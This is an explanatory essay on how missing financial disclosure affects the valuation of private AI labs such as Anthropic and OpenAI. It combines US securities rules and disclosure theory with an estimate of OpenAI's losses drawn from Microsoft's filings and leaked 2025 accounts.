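# Does Missing Financial Disclosure Make a Trillion-Dollar AI Lab Hard to Value?

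## What a private company must publish, and how prices use what companies publish

Companies that train large AI models need enormous sums for computing. For years they raised most of that money from venture funds, technology companies and sovereign wealth funds rather than by selling shares on a stock exchange. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), which AllMind, a vendor of financial research tools, compiled from filings and company statements. At the time, Anthropic had published no audited accounts and no figure for profit, loss or gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the product, which for an AI lab is mostly computing). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had not published its accounts either.

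An outsider judging such a valuation faces two problems that are easy to confuse. The company's current finances are hidden, including what it earns, what it spends and what it has promised to pay. Its future is also uncertain, even to its own managers, and most of the valuation rests on revenue that does not exist yet. Published accounts would reveal the company's current finances but leave most of the uncertainty about its future. Which problem is larger is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on how private companies are valued and what the law makes them publish.

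### Where a valuation comes from

A private company's post-money valuation is the price per share in its latest funding round multiplied by its fully diluted share count after the round. A fully diluted count includes every share that would exist if holders exercised or converted all their options, notes and other rights to shares. Suppose a company has 75 million shares in issue, has granted its employees options on another 15 million, and sells investors 10 million new shares at $10 each. Its post-money valuation is 100 million shares at $10, or $1 billion. Counting only the 85 million shares that exist after the deal would give $850 million. The pre-money valuation, the company's worth before the cash arrived, is $1 billion minus the $100 million investors paid, or $900 million.

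The investors in this example paid $100 million for a tenth of the company, and the $1 billion valuation comes from applying their price to all the other shares. In Anthropic's May 2026 round, the new money was 6.7% of the headline valuation. A stock exchange listing uses the same arithmetic. SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI developer xAI, sold 555,555,555 shares at $135 in its initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the general public) in June 2026. AllMind multiplies that price by the 13.08 billion shares outstanding afterwards and gets $1.765 trillion, though only about 4% of the shares were on sale. Applying one price to every share also treats all shares as equally valuable, but in private companies they often aren't, because investors in funding rounds usually get rights that ordinary shareholders lack.

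In both private rounds and IPOs, the sale of a small fraction of a company's shares sets the price, but the buyers and the information they have differ. In a private round, a handful of large investors negotiate with the company, usually after seeing its figures under a confidentiality agreement. In an IPO, banks canvass hundreds of institutions that all have the same public document, and from the next morning anyone can trade using it. A private valuation stays the same until the next round.

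### What the law requires

Most duties under US securities law arise from the sale of shares. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that offers shares must register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) unless an exemption applies. Private companies rely on these exemptions. *The SEC's Ambitious Deregulatory Rulemaking Agenda* (2026), a memorandum by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, lists the main ones. Rules 506(b) and 506(c) of Regulation D matter most for large funding rounds because neither caps the amount raised. A company that uses Rule 506(b) may not advertise the offering. One that uses Rule 506(c) may advertise, but it must sell only to accredited investors and verify that they qualify. Individuals count as accredited if they earn more than $200,000 a year ($300,000 for a couple) or have a net worth above $1 million. Cleary Gottlieb notes that the SEC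 has not adjusted these amounts since 1982, so inflation alone has let many more people qualify.

When every buyer is accredited, no rule prescribes what the company must tell them. The buyers negotiate for information, and a fund investing a billion dollars can get a lot of it. Fraud rules still apply, so the company may not lie to the buyers or mislead them with half-truths, but it has to tell the general public almost nothing. The public gets Form D, a short notice that lists the company's name, its directors and senior officers, and the amount it is raising. The form also has a line for the company's revenue range, which the company may decline to fill in.

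A company that never makes a public offering can still have to report publicly if enough people hold its shares. Under Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, as the SEC summarises it, a company must register a class of shares once it has more than $10 million of total assets and the class has either 2,000 holders of record or 500 who are not accredited investors. Under the SEC's 2016 rules, the company measures both on the last day of its fiscal year and then has 120 days to register. Once registered, it must file the same annual and quarterly reports as a listed company.

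A large private company can avoid meeting this test for a long time. Any AI lab easily exceeds the $10 million asset threshold, so only the number of holders can keep it out, and that number is counted narrowly. The law firm Gibson Dunn explains that a holder "of record" is a person or entity on the company's own share register. A fund that pools the money of several thousand people therefore usually counts as one holder, although the SEC's rules let it look through an arrangement that exists mainly to avoid the threshold. Before 2012 the limit was 500 holders of any kind. According to Ward and Smith's *Exchange Act Registration and Reporting Triggers*, the JOBS Act of that year raised the limit and generally excluded people who received their shares as pay. Private companies also tend to keep a right to veto share transfers, which gives them direct control over the count. The test does not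 consider revenue, the number of customers or valuation, so a company can be worth a trillion dollars without having to publish accounts.

Most companies that start publishing do so because they have chosen to list their shares. The central document is the prospectus, which a US company files on Form S-1 before it sells shares to the public. It contains audited accounts, usually for three years, and management's explanation of them. It also describes the company's risks, its share classes and their voting rights, its dealings with large shareholders, and its material contracts. SEC staff comment on whether the disclosure is complete and clear, but they do not judge whether the price is fair or the business is sound.

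A company may first submit a confidential draft of this document for SEC staff to review. Congress introduced the procedure in 2012 for companies with less than $1 billion of annual revenue, and SEC staff opened it to all companies in 2017 and widened it again in March 2025. The company must publish the S-1 and every earlier draft at least 15 days before its road show, the round of meetings at which managers present the company to investors. Anthropic announced on June 1, 2026 that it had submitted such a draft. The notice was a few sentences long and gave neither the number of shares nor a price, because the SEC's Rule 135 permits only a bare notice. A week later OpenAI said that it too had recently submitted a draft, adding that "it may be a while" before anything followed. Anthropic's prospectus became public in October, so the SEC had the company's accounts for about four months before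 the public did.

After listing, a company must file an annual report with audited accounts (Form 10-K) and, after each of the first three quarters, a quarterly report whose accounts an auditor has reviewed but not fully audited (Form 10-Q). It reports important events, such as a major contract, a change of chief executive or a set of quarterly results, on Form 8-K, generally within four business days. Rice Business' *10-Q Rarely Breaks Earnings News So Why Keep It* notes that Regulation Fair Disclosure also stops a listed company from giving material news to favoured investors before the public has it. Private companies can lawfully give selected investors such news, and they do so every time they raise money.

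Filings help the public partly by describing companies in standard terms. Private AI labs have mostly announced run-rate revenue, which is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year. It has no standard definition, and auditors don't check it. Filings contain recognised revenue, which is the revenue that accounting rules allow a company to count for a period that has ended. In a fast-growing company, the two figures can differ widely even when both are correct. If monthly revenue rises in even steps from $200 million in January to $1 billion in December, the company can announce a run-rate of $12 billion in December, while its accounts for the year show $7.2 billion.

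### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

The SEC spent much of 2026 proposing to reduce what listed companies publish. Its chair, Paul Atkins, groups the proposals under the slogan "Make IPOs Great Again." The idea is that companies stay private because being public is costly, so lowering the cost will bring more of them to market.

The most contested proposal came on May 5, 2026. It would let a listed company file one half-year report, on a new Form 10-S, in place of its three quarterly ones, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). Companies have had to report quarterly since 1970, according to A&O Shearman's *SEC proposes amendments to permit optional semiannual reporting*. A company would choose by ticking a box on its annual report and would then have 40 or 45 days after the half-year to file. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes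 Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S* adds that companies would still have to report major events on Form 8-K and that the fraud rules would still apply. Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, argued that rigid rules had kept companies and their investors from deciding how often to report.

Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, tracked the comment letters and found that 99.5% of more than 170,000 opposed the plan as of August 8, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. Letter counts reflect how well opponents organised as much as the merit of their case, so the specialists' objections carry more weight. Four accounting professors at the Wharton School concluded that the plan overstates the benefits of half-yearly reporting and understates the harms, as reported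 in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026). Rice Business describes a comment letter from other academics who favour letting companies choose how often to report, partly because the quarterly report rarely contains earnings news that investors have not already seen. The quarterly report is more valuable as a standard record that every company files in the same way. In late November 2026 the plan was still a proposal.

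For most large companies, reporting every six months instead of every three makes a modest difference. The difference would be larger for an AI lab. Anthropic stated a revenue run-rate of $14 billion in February 2026 and $47 billion in May, so a reader of half-yearly accounts could be relying on figures from when the company was about a third of its current size.

The SEC made two further proposals on May 19. According to Davis Polk's *SEC proposes reforms to registered offerings and public company reporting framework*, one would make it easier for listed companies to sell more shares, and the other would extend lighter disclosure to many more of them. RegAlert's *SEC Proposes Transformative Reforms to Help Public Companies Conduct Registered Offerings* (2026) reports that about 81% of listed companies would qualify for reduced disclosure. The threshold for the most demanding category would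 rise to $2 billion, which a company near a trillion dollars far exceeds. The package also includes a five-year "on-ramp" for newly listed companies. If that covers companies of every size, a lab could use it in the years when outsiders know least about it. Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures* reports that in November the SEC also proposed to shorten what companies disclose about executive pay.

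The SEC is considering changes to who may invest in private companies, not to what those companies must publish. Cleary Gottlieb discusses ideas including an exam that would let people qualify as accredited investors regardless of wealth, and a sliding scale that would let others put a limited share of their income into private companies. The commission held an open meeting on September 30, 2026 on proposals to widen retail access to private markets, according to Newsroom America. Critics of the wider agenda say companies stay private because private money has become so easy to raise, so trimming listed companies' reports would sacrifice information and bring few new listings. If the SEC both trims those reports and widens access to private markets, the gap between public and private disclosure will narrow, mostly because public companies will disclose less, and more small investors will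 hold shares in companies that publish nothing.

### How prices take in what companies publish

The standard account of how information gets into prices is the efficient market hypothesis, which the economist Eugene Fama set out in a 1970 survey, *Efficient Capital Markets*. A market is efficient with respect to some information if nobody can earn abnormal returns by trading on it, because the price already reflects it. Fama distinguished three forms of the hypothesis. In the weak form, the price reflects past prices. In the semi-strong form, it reflects all public information, including filed accounts. In the strong form, it also reflects private information, so even an insider could not earn abnormal returns.

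Most of the evidence for listed shares supports something near semi-strong efficiency, at least for large companies in the hours and days after an announcement. This evidence is of limited use for valuing a trillion-dollar lab, because a price can reflect all public information and still be far from the company's true worth if that information is thin. Fama also stressed that testing whether a price is efficient requires a model of what the price should have been, so a failed test may be the fault of the model rather than the market. Such a model is hard to find for a company with no close peers.

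Even under the semi-strong form, prices reflect published accounts only if somebody reads them. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz showed why this rules out perfect efficiency. If prices already reflected all information, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it, and the information would have no way of reaching prices. They concluded that a market with costly information must settle at an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices reveal enough to be useful but leave enough unrevealed to compensate the people who do the research.

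Their model makes this exact. A share pays off $u = \theta + \varepsilon$. A trader can learn $\theta$ by paying a cost $c$, and nobody can learn $\varepsilon$ in advance. The number of shares on offer varies at random, so a trader who sees a high price cannot tell whether informed buyers pushed it up or sellers happened to be scarce. Traders pay for the information until the informed and the uninformed are equally well off. Let $\rho^2$ be the share of the variation in $\theta$ that an uninformed trader can read off the price, let $a$ be the traders' aversion to risk, and let $n$ be the variance of $\theta$ divided by the variance of $\varepsilon$. In equilibrium

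$$1-\rho^2 = \frac{e^{2ac}-1}{n}.$$

The left side is the share of learnable information that the price does not reveal. It grows when research costs more, as we would expect under secrecy, since piecing together a company's finances from leaks and supplier contracts costs more than downloading a filing. It also grows when $n$ is small, meaning that research can uncover little compared with what it cannot. Investors then have less reason to look for even the knowable facts.

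### When silence is informative

A company with good accounts seems to have good reason to show them even if the law doesn't require it. In 1981 Grossman and the economist Paul Milgrom separately used this idea to argue that voluntary disclosure should be nearly complete.

Suppose companies are worth anything from 0 to 100, every value is equally likely, and each company knows its own value while buyers know only the range. If no company published its accounts, buyers would pay the average, 50. A company worth 80 would do better to publish and get 80, and so would every company worth more than 50. Buyers would then know that the silent companies are worth between 0 and 50, and would offer 25. Companies worth between 25 and 50 would now gain by publishing, which would lower the offer to 12.5. This would continue until only the worst company had nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call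 this unravelling, and it implies that buyers should treat silence as bad news.

By this reasoning, the mandatory US disclosure rules described earlier would be nearly redundant, and buyers could infer that a lab hiding its margins has poor ones. But the argument holds only if publishing costs nothing, buyers can trust what a company publishes, and buyers know that the company has the information it is withholding. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 what happens when the last condition fails. If a quarter of the companies in the example don't know their own value, a company may be silent because it has nothing to publish. The price of a silent company then stops falling at 33.3. Companies that know they are worth more than that publish, and those that know they are worth less stay silent. Buyers pay 33.3 for any silent company, which is the true average value of all silent companies. If only 4% of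 companies don't know their own value, the price falls further, to 16.7.

Dye's exception only partly fits an AI lab. A lab certainly knows its revenue and cash balance, so buyers cannot attribute silence about those to ignorance. But its managers may not have firm figures for the quantities that drive a long-range valuation, such as its margin in five years or how long a new model will earn money before a better one replaces it, so ignorance could explain silence about those.

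Companies may also stay silent because publishing is costly. If publishing costs a company 10 in the same example, perhaps because competitors and customers learn how far it could cut its prices, all companies worth less than 20 stay silent. Robert Verrecchia analysed this case in 1983. A lab that sells access to its models in a price war and buys computing from a few large suppliers has a clear reason to keep its margins private even when they are good.

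The most important exception to unravelling for private companies is that they have to persuade only the investors in their next round, who see the accounts in confidence, and not the public. A good company can get its price from those investors while staying silent in public, so its silence doesn't distinguish it from a bad company. A company preparing to list also has an innocent legal reason for silence, because lawyers discourage any statement that might look like an attempt to sell shares before the prospectus is out. AllMind found no revenue figure in Anthropic's own announcements between the confidential draft of June 1 and early September, although the company had stated a new run-rate every month or two in the spring. That pattern looks far more like legal caution than a collapse in sales.

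Outsiders may be unable to check a valuation set by investors with private access to the company's information, but that does not show the price is wrong. Private access does not guarantee an accurate price either, because the investors in a round are few, and some of them also sell computing to the company and profit from its growth in ways that an ordinary shareholder does not.

### Disclosure and the cost of capital

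Missing disclosure can lower a company's share price as well as make it less precise. The usual claim is that investors demand a higher return from a company they know less about, so better accounts reduce its cost of capital, which is the return investors expect on its shares. The objection from finance theory is that investors hold many companies, so their errors about any one of them should average out across the portfolio. They would then earn no extra return for holding a company they know less about.

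Lambert, Leuz and Verrecchia (2007), in *Accounting Information, Disclosure, and the Cost of Capital*, found an effect that survives the objection. They work with the capital asset pricing model, in which a share's price equals its expected payoff minus a deduction for risk, all discounted at the risk-free rate:

$$P_j = \frac{E(V_j) - \frac{1}{N\tau}\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(V_j, \sum_k V_k\right)}{1+R_f}.$$

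Here $V_j$ is the company's future cash flow, the sum runs over all companies in the market, $R_f$ is the risk-free rate and $N\tau$ is the combined risk tolerance of the $N$ investors. The deduction depends on how strongly the company's cash flow moves with the total cash flow of all companies. The part due to the variance of the company's own cash flow shrinks to zero as the number of companies and investors grows, so the objection is right about that part. But the total effect of the covariances with other companies does not shrink, because the number of covariances grows with the market.

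Disclosure acts on those covariances. Suppose a company publishes a signal $Z_j = V_j + \varepsilon_j$, its cash flow plus some measurement error. Lambert and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{Cov}(V_j, V_k \mid Z_j) = \mathrm{Cov}(V_j, V_k)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(Z_j)}.$$

After the disclosure, each covariance equals its old value multiplied by the share of the signal that is noise. A signal that is all noise leaves the covariance unchanged, while a perfect signal reduces it to zero, because investors then know exactly what the company will pay and no uncertainty remains that could move with the market.

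In an invented example, the expected cash flow is 100, the risk deduction is 10 and the risk-free rate is 4%, so the price is 90/1.04, or 86.5, and the expected return is 15.6%. If the company then publishes a signal and half of the signal's variance is noise, the deduction falls to 5, the price rises to 91.3 and the expected return drops to 9.5%. If nine-tenths of the variance is noise, the deduction falls only to 9 and the price rises by about 1%. This last case is closer to the position of a young company whose accounts for last year are a poor guide to cash flows ten years out. Disclosure therefore has a definite value in the theory, but that value depends on how much the accounts reveal about the distant future, which may not be much for an AI lab.

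In the paper, better accounts may also stop managers from diverting money to themselves, which raises the price and in general lowers the cost of capital. They may also change what the company invests in, which can raise or lower the cost of capital. Disclosure by one company also helps investors assess others, so a prospectus from one AI lab should make its rivals somewhat easier to value. *Information Asymmetry, Information Precision, and the Cost of Capital*, a later paper by Lambert, Leuz and Verrecchia, adds that under perfect competition the cost of capital depends on the average precision of investors' information rather than how unequally they share it. A private funding round is far from perfectly competitive. Its investors also hold stakes too large to diversify easily, so they may well require a higher return for the company's own variance, which diversification removes in the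 model.

The evidence on real companies mostly agrees with the theory in direction, though there is some dispute over the cause. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 and investors grew suspicious of corporate accounts, Christian Leuz and Catherine Schrand examined firms that responded by expanding their financial reports. The extra disclosure lowered those firms' cost of capital, according to NBER's *Disclosure and the Cost of Capital*. But firms that disclose more also tend to have higher-quality earnings figures. *A Re-Examination of the Cost of Capital Benefits from Higher-Quality Disclosures* (Heflin, Moon and Wallace, 2016) describes an earlier study by Francis, Nanda and Olsson in which the link between disclosure and cost of capital weakened considerably or vanished after controlling for earnings quality. Changes in disclosure law offer cleaner tests because companies do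 not choose them.

If the theory is right, a company's opacity (outsiders' lack of reliable information about its finances) lowers its valuation. A valuation near a trillion dollars is therefore weak evidence that disclosure does not matter, because it might have been even higher if the company had published its finances.

### An example with two sources of error

A company is hard to value when the range of error around its valuation is wide, which is different from its valuation being discounted for opacity. A small calculation, using illustrative figures rather than estimates, separates the two sources of that width.

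Suppose an outsider estimates a company's value, and the error is measured in the natural logarithm of value, so that an estimate of twice the true value counts the same as an estimate of half. The error has two independent parts. Uncertainty about present finances has a standard deviation of 0.3, so it typically puts the true value about 35% above the estimate or 26% below it. Uncertainty about future growth has a standard deviation of 0.6. Independent errors add in squares, so the total is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.6^2} \approx 0.67$. Full disclosure removes the uncertainty about present finances and leaves 0.60, which reduces the error by only about a tenth. If the two figures were swapped, the total before disclosure would still be 0.67, but full disclosure would cut it to 0.30.

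| | Finances 0.3, growth 0.6 | Finances 0.6, growth 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total error before disclosure | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Total error after full disclosure | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Typical range around a $1 trillion estimate, before | $0.51–1.96 trillion | $0.51–1.96 trillion |
| The same range, after | $0.55–1.82 trillion | $0.74–1.35 trillion |

The two columns are identical until the company publishes something, so an outsider can't tell which column a lab belongs in just from knowing that estimates of its value are very uncertain.

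Assuming that the two errors are independent tilts the result against disclosure, because present finances may well provide information about growth. A lab that already earns a good margin on each customer is in a better position to grow than one that loses money on every sale. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the total in the left-hand column starts at 0.79. Full disclosure lowers it to 0.52, because knowing present finances also reduces uncertainty about growth. That is a cut of about a third, compared with a tenth when the errors are independent. Leaks and company announcements have the opposite effect, because they leave less for disclosure to reveal. If they have already halved the uncertainty about present finances to 0.15, the total with independent errors is 0.62 before the prospectus, which can then lower it only slightly.

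Research by investors widens the contrast. The model of Grossman and Stiglitz applies only loosely here, since it does not use logarithms. In its terms, the error about present finances is the part investors can learn, growth is the part nobody can learn, and $n$ is the ratio of the first variance to the second. Suppose the cost term $e^{2ac}-1$ is 0.1. If the error is 0.3 for finances and 0.6 for growth, $n$ is 0.25 and the price leaves 40% of the learnable information unrevealed. If the two figures are swapped, $n$ is 4 and the unrevealed share is 2.5%.

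The calculation also makes it possible to predict what happens when a company that has published nothing issues a full prospectus. Outsiders' estimates should move by roughly the size of the error that the prospectus removes. If ignorance of present finances was 0.3, a typical revision is 35% up or 26% down, and if it was 0.6, a typical revision is 82% up or 45% down. The uncertainty that remains, seen in the spread of analysts' estimates and later swings in the share price, is mainly about the future. A small revision at one company could be luck, and a share price may barely move if the investors who set it had already seen the books. With those cautions, OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX and the office-rental company WeWork, which abandoned its IPO in 2019 within weeks of publishing its prospectus, can be used to test whether ignorance of present finances or uncertainty about the future is the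 larger part of the error.

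## OpenAI: estimating the finances of a company that has not filed publicly

OpenAI raised money at a valuation of $852 billion in March 2026 and at $1.25 trillion in November, both times without publishing accounts. It submitted a confidential draft prospectus in June but had not published one by mid-November. The company plans to list in 2027, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Outsiders have relied on the run-rate revenue that OpenAI discloses, the filings of listed companies that own part of it, and leaked documents. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 leaked in June 2026, which makes it possible to check the earlier estimates.

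### How the valuation rose

OpenAI's valuation was about $29 billion in 2023 and roughly $300 billion in early 2025, according to Mawson (2026), in *OpenAI’s trillion-dollar question*. The round that closed at the end of March 2026 brought in $122 billion of committed capital at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. Some articles instead give the round's pre-money valuation of $730 billion, which distorts comparisons. In September, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*, wrote that $1.5 trillion would roughly double OpenAI's latest valuation, but it would be double only the pre-money figure and 76% more than the post-money one.

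The September talks began when investors approached OpenAI with a proposal at $1.2 trillion. OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion, citing demand for its coding tool Codex and its latest models. In early October, the *Financial Times* put the valuation under discussion at roughly $1.4 trillion. By October 25 the target was down to $1.25 trillion, with the investment firm Coatue and investors from the United Arab Emirates expected to supply up to $30 billion, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026).

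Investors sent the first $11 billion on November 6, and Bloomberg's sources expected up to $9 billion more. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the round was still open and its valuation was nearly 50% higher than in March. CNBC put the total at $15 billion by November 12, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). That was 1.2% of the $1.25 trillion headline valuation.

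### What run-rate revenue can show

OpenAI's monthly revenue had reached $2 billion by the end of 2025, according to 赵 (2026), in *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍*, a Chinese-language summary of *Financial Times* reporting. That is an annual run-rate of $24 billion. OpenAI's audited revenue for all of 2025 was $13.07 billion, just over half as much, which is a normal gap for a company growing this fast. The March valuation of $852 billion was 36 times the run-rate and 65 times audited 2025 revenue.

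In the autumn of 2026, reported figures for OpenAI's annualized revenue differed by about $20 billion. Late in September, several news outlets put it at about $70 billion. On October 8, the *Financial Times*, citing documents that OpenAI had shared with its backers, put it at close to $50 billion. Shares in AI companies fell on the news (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*).

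The gap came from how sales through partners are counted, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, and the provider keeps $20. Anthropic counts $100 as revenue and $20 as an expense. For certain partner sales, OpenAI counts only its own $80. Both methods comply with US accounting rules, under which the right method depends on who controls the service and is responsible for delivering it. Profit is the same either way. Sources told Mills that the $70 billion was an attempt to state OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies on the same basis.

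If that explanation is complete, nothing about OpenAI's business changed on October 8. But anyone who had valued the company as a multiple of revenue had to redo the calculation, since $1.25 trillion is 18 times $70 billion but 25 times $50 billion. A one-sentence definition of the figure would have removed the gap between the two run-rates. On the logarithmic scale of the earlier example, that gap is 0.34, slightly more than the 0.3 allowed there for all ignorance about present finances.

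Even the $50 billion fits badly with other reports. Deutscher gives it as a 77% increase on a year earlier, which implies about $28 billion in September 2025. But OpenAI's monthly revenue three months later implied only $24 billion. Revenue seems unlikely to have fallen that autumn when the company was growing so fast, so the two figures probably use different definitions or one of them is wrong.

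Run-rates are useful because they are recent. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that growth had slowed in the first half of 2026 and picked up after a model launch in June. Annual accounts for 2025 could not have shown either change. But a run-rate leaves out costs, cash and obligations, which matter at least as much for a company that spends far more than it earns.

### Working backwards from Microsoft's results

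Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and, as a listed company, has to publish quarterly results. It accounts for the stake by the equity method, which companies use for investments that give them significant influence but not control. Each quarter, Microsoft includes its share of OpenAI's profit or loss in its own income, even if no cash changes hands. Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* quotes the relevant passage from Microsoft's quarterly report and says that Microsoft had paid in $11.6 billion of a promised $13 billion by September 30, 2025.

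Microsoft (2025) reported that its investments in OpenAI reduced its net income by $3.086 billion in the quarter that ended on that date, compared with $523 million a year earlier. If Microsoft bears losses in proportion to its 27% stake, OpenAI's total loss was $3.1 billion divided by 27%, or $11.5 billion, the figure in Windows Central's headline.

That division ignores tax and probably uses the wrong stake. A loss on an investment usually lowers the owner's tax, so the fall in Microsoft's net income is smaller than its share of OpenAI's loss. If $M$ is the fall in net income, $t$ the tax rate and $s$ the stake, OpenAI's loss is

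$$L = \frac{M}{s\,(1-t)}.$$

Microsoft's release gives no pre-tax figure for OpenAI, so an outsider has to assume a tax rate. Microsoft's share of the loss before tax is $3.91 billion at the US federal rate of 21%, or $3.81 billion at Microsoft's overall 19.1% rate for the quarter ($6.55 billion of tax on $34.30 billion of income).

Microsoft's balance sheet provides a rough check on these numbers, because a loss under the equity method also reduces the investment's value on the owner's books. The line for "equity and other investments" fell by $3.94 billion during the quarter, from $15.41 billion to $11.47 billion. The match may be partly coincidence, since the line includes Microsoft's other holdings.

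The 27% stake dates from OpenAI's corporate restructuring, which Microsoft described in a blog post on October 28, 2025, four weeks after the quarter ended. Longport's *Microsoft's financial report leaked OpenAI's financial data* gives 32.5% as the actual holding for the quarter. The estimate changes depending on which stake is used.

| OpenAI's implied loss, July to September 2025 | No tax adjustment | Tax at 19.1% | Tax at 21% |
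|---|---|---|---|
| Stake of 27% | $11.4 billion | $14.1 billion | $14.5 billion |
| Stake of 32.5% | $9.5 billion | $11.7 billion | $12.0 billion |

The two errors in the simple division nearly cancel, because correcting for tax raises the estimate and correcting the stake lowers it. heise online's *Microsoft quarterly report reveals double-digit billion loss at OpenAI* put the loss at up to $12.1 billion, which matches the result of adjusting the rounded $3.1 billion for a 21% tax rate and a 32.5% stake.

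The true range is wider than the table's, because a company's share of losses can differ from its share of ownership. Before the restructuring, investors held claims on OpenAI's profits that differed from ordinary shares. According to Klover.ai, a research company that Mawson cites, Microsoft was entitled to 75% of profits until it had recovered its investment, then to 49% up to a cap. When owners don't split profits in proportion to ownership, accountants may not split losses that way either.

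This method also works only in some quarters. Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2025 did not break down its $4.7 billion of "other, net" expenses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's OpenAI losses hidden as part of $4.7 billion 'other' expense*, so outsiders could not isolate OpenAI's part. For the quarter to December 2025, Microsoft (2026) reported a net gain of $7.6 billion from its OpenAI investments. Dividing that gain by 27% would imply an absurd quarterly profit of $28 billion at OpenAI.

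The restructuring explains the gain. Microsoft's later accounts refer to a "dilution gain", which an owner books when a company it partly owns issues new shares at a high price. Suppose an investor owns 30% of a company with $10 billion of net assets and carries the stake at $3 billion. The company sells new shares for $20 billion, and the investor's stake falls to 25%. The stake is now worth 25% of $30 billion on the investor's books, or $7.5 billion, so the investor records a $4.5 billion gain without selling anything. The gain reflects the price that new investors paid and doesn't measure the company's operating results that quarter.

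### What the leaked accounts contained

Ed Zitron, a writer whose newsletter is strongly critical of the AI industry's finances, published the original report, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026), on June 15, 2026. It gave figures from audited documents, which the *Financial Times* verified independently. Larger outlets then repeated the figures, including Fortune in *OpenAI’s financials have leaked, showing $21 billion in losses* (Edwards, 2026).

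| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |
| Net loss before division among owners | 8.84 | 60.35 |
| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | 5.09 | 38.53 |

The $38.5 billion loss in most headlines is the part of OpenAI's net loss attributed to OpenAI itself, excluding the share of outside owners of its subsidiaries. The operating loss was $20.92 billion. A $41.55 billion charge for changes in the fair value of convertible interests and warrants, partly offset by about $2.1 billion from interest and other items, brought the net loss to $60.35 billion. Outside owners bore $21.82 billion of that, leaving $38.53 billion for OpenAI. Group accounts normally include the whole of a subsidiary's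 loss and then divide it among the subsidiary's owners. Zitron describes this division as removing costs and found its meaning unclear.

The fair-value charge arose because, before the restructuring, OpenAI's investors held interests that could convert into shares rather than shares themselves. US accounting rules treat such interests as liabilities, which the company must revalue as its own valuation rises. If investors pay $10 billion for the right to a tenth of a company worth $100 billion and its valuation triples, the company owes them $30 billion on paper and books a $20 billion loss. It has paid out nothing, and its business may be doing very well. Much of OpenAI's reported loss therefore came from its rising valuation. People familiar with the accounts told the *Financial Times* that they did not expect the charge to recur.

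The same people said that the loss was about $8 billion excluding that charge and other non-cash items, such as pay in shares and computing covered by Microsoft credits. This is the closest of these figures to OpenAI's cash loss, but it understates what the business costs to run, because paying staff in shares dilutes the other owners and OpenAI must pay cash for the same computing once the credits run out. The operating loss of $20.92 billion is a better guide to those costs.

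The trend also depends on which loss is measured. The loss attributable to OpenAI rose 7.6-fold in a year, the "nearly 8X" in Zitron's title, while the operating loss rose 2.4-fold and revenue rose 3.5-fold. The operating loss per dollar of revenue therefore fell from $2.37 to $1.60, which is still a heavy loss. Edwards describes these figures as what OpenAI spent to earn each dollar, but it spent $3.37 and $2.60.

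### How the earlier estimates compare

Outsiders had the revenue figure right. Days before the leak, Mawson's article included an estimate of $13 billion, although it assigned the sum to 2026 instead of 2025. Their cost estimates were much worse. Klover.ai had described an adjusted gross margin that fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, while the leaked accounts imply a rise from 28% to 43%. The two could be compatible if the adjusted measure includes costs that the accounts place elsewhere, such as computing for free ChatGPT users, but outsiders can't tell without the notes to the accounts. The direction of the margin matters a great deal for a valuation, because a lab whose margin improves as it grows has a very different future from one whose margin shrinks.

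The estimates from Microsoft's results are harder to check, because the leaked figures cover whole years. In 2025 OpenAI's operating loss averaged $5.2 billion a quarter, and its net loss before the division among owners averaged $15.1 billion. The estimate of about $12 billion for July to September is between the two. If all of it had been operating loss, the other three quarters would have averaged only $3 billion each, which is hard to believe. Microsoft's share probably included part of the fair-value charge.

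The figures for 2024 support this reading. OpenAI's net loss that year, $8.84 billion, was almost the same as its operating loss, so no large non-operating charge distorts the comparison. Microsoft's results show reductions in net income of $523 million and $939 million for the last two quarters of 2024. With a 21% tax rate and a 32.5% stake, these imply losses at OpenAI of $2.0 billion and $3.7 billion. That leaves $3.1 billion for the first half of the year, which is plausible for a company whose costs were rising. This is only a loose check, because a 27% stake would also give a plausible split.

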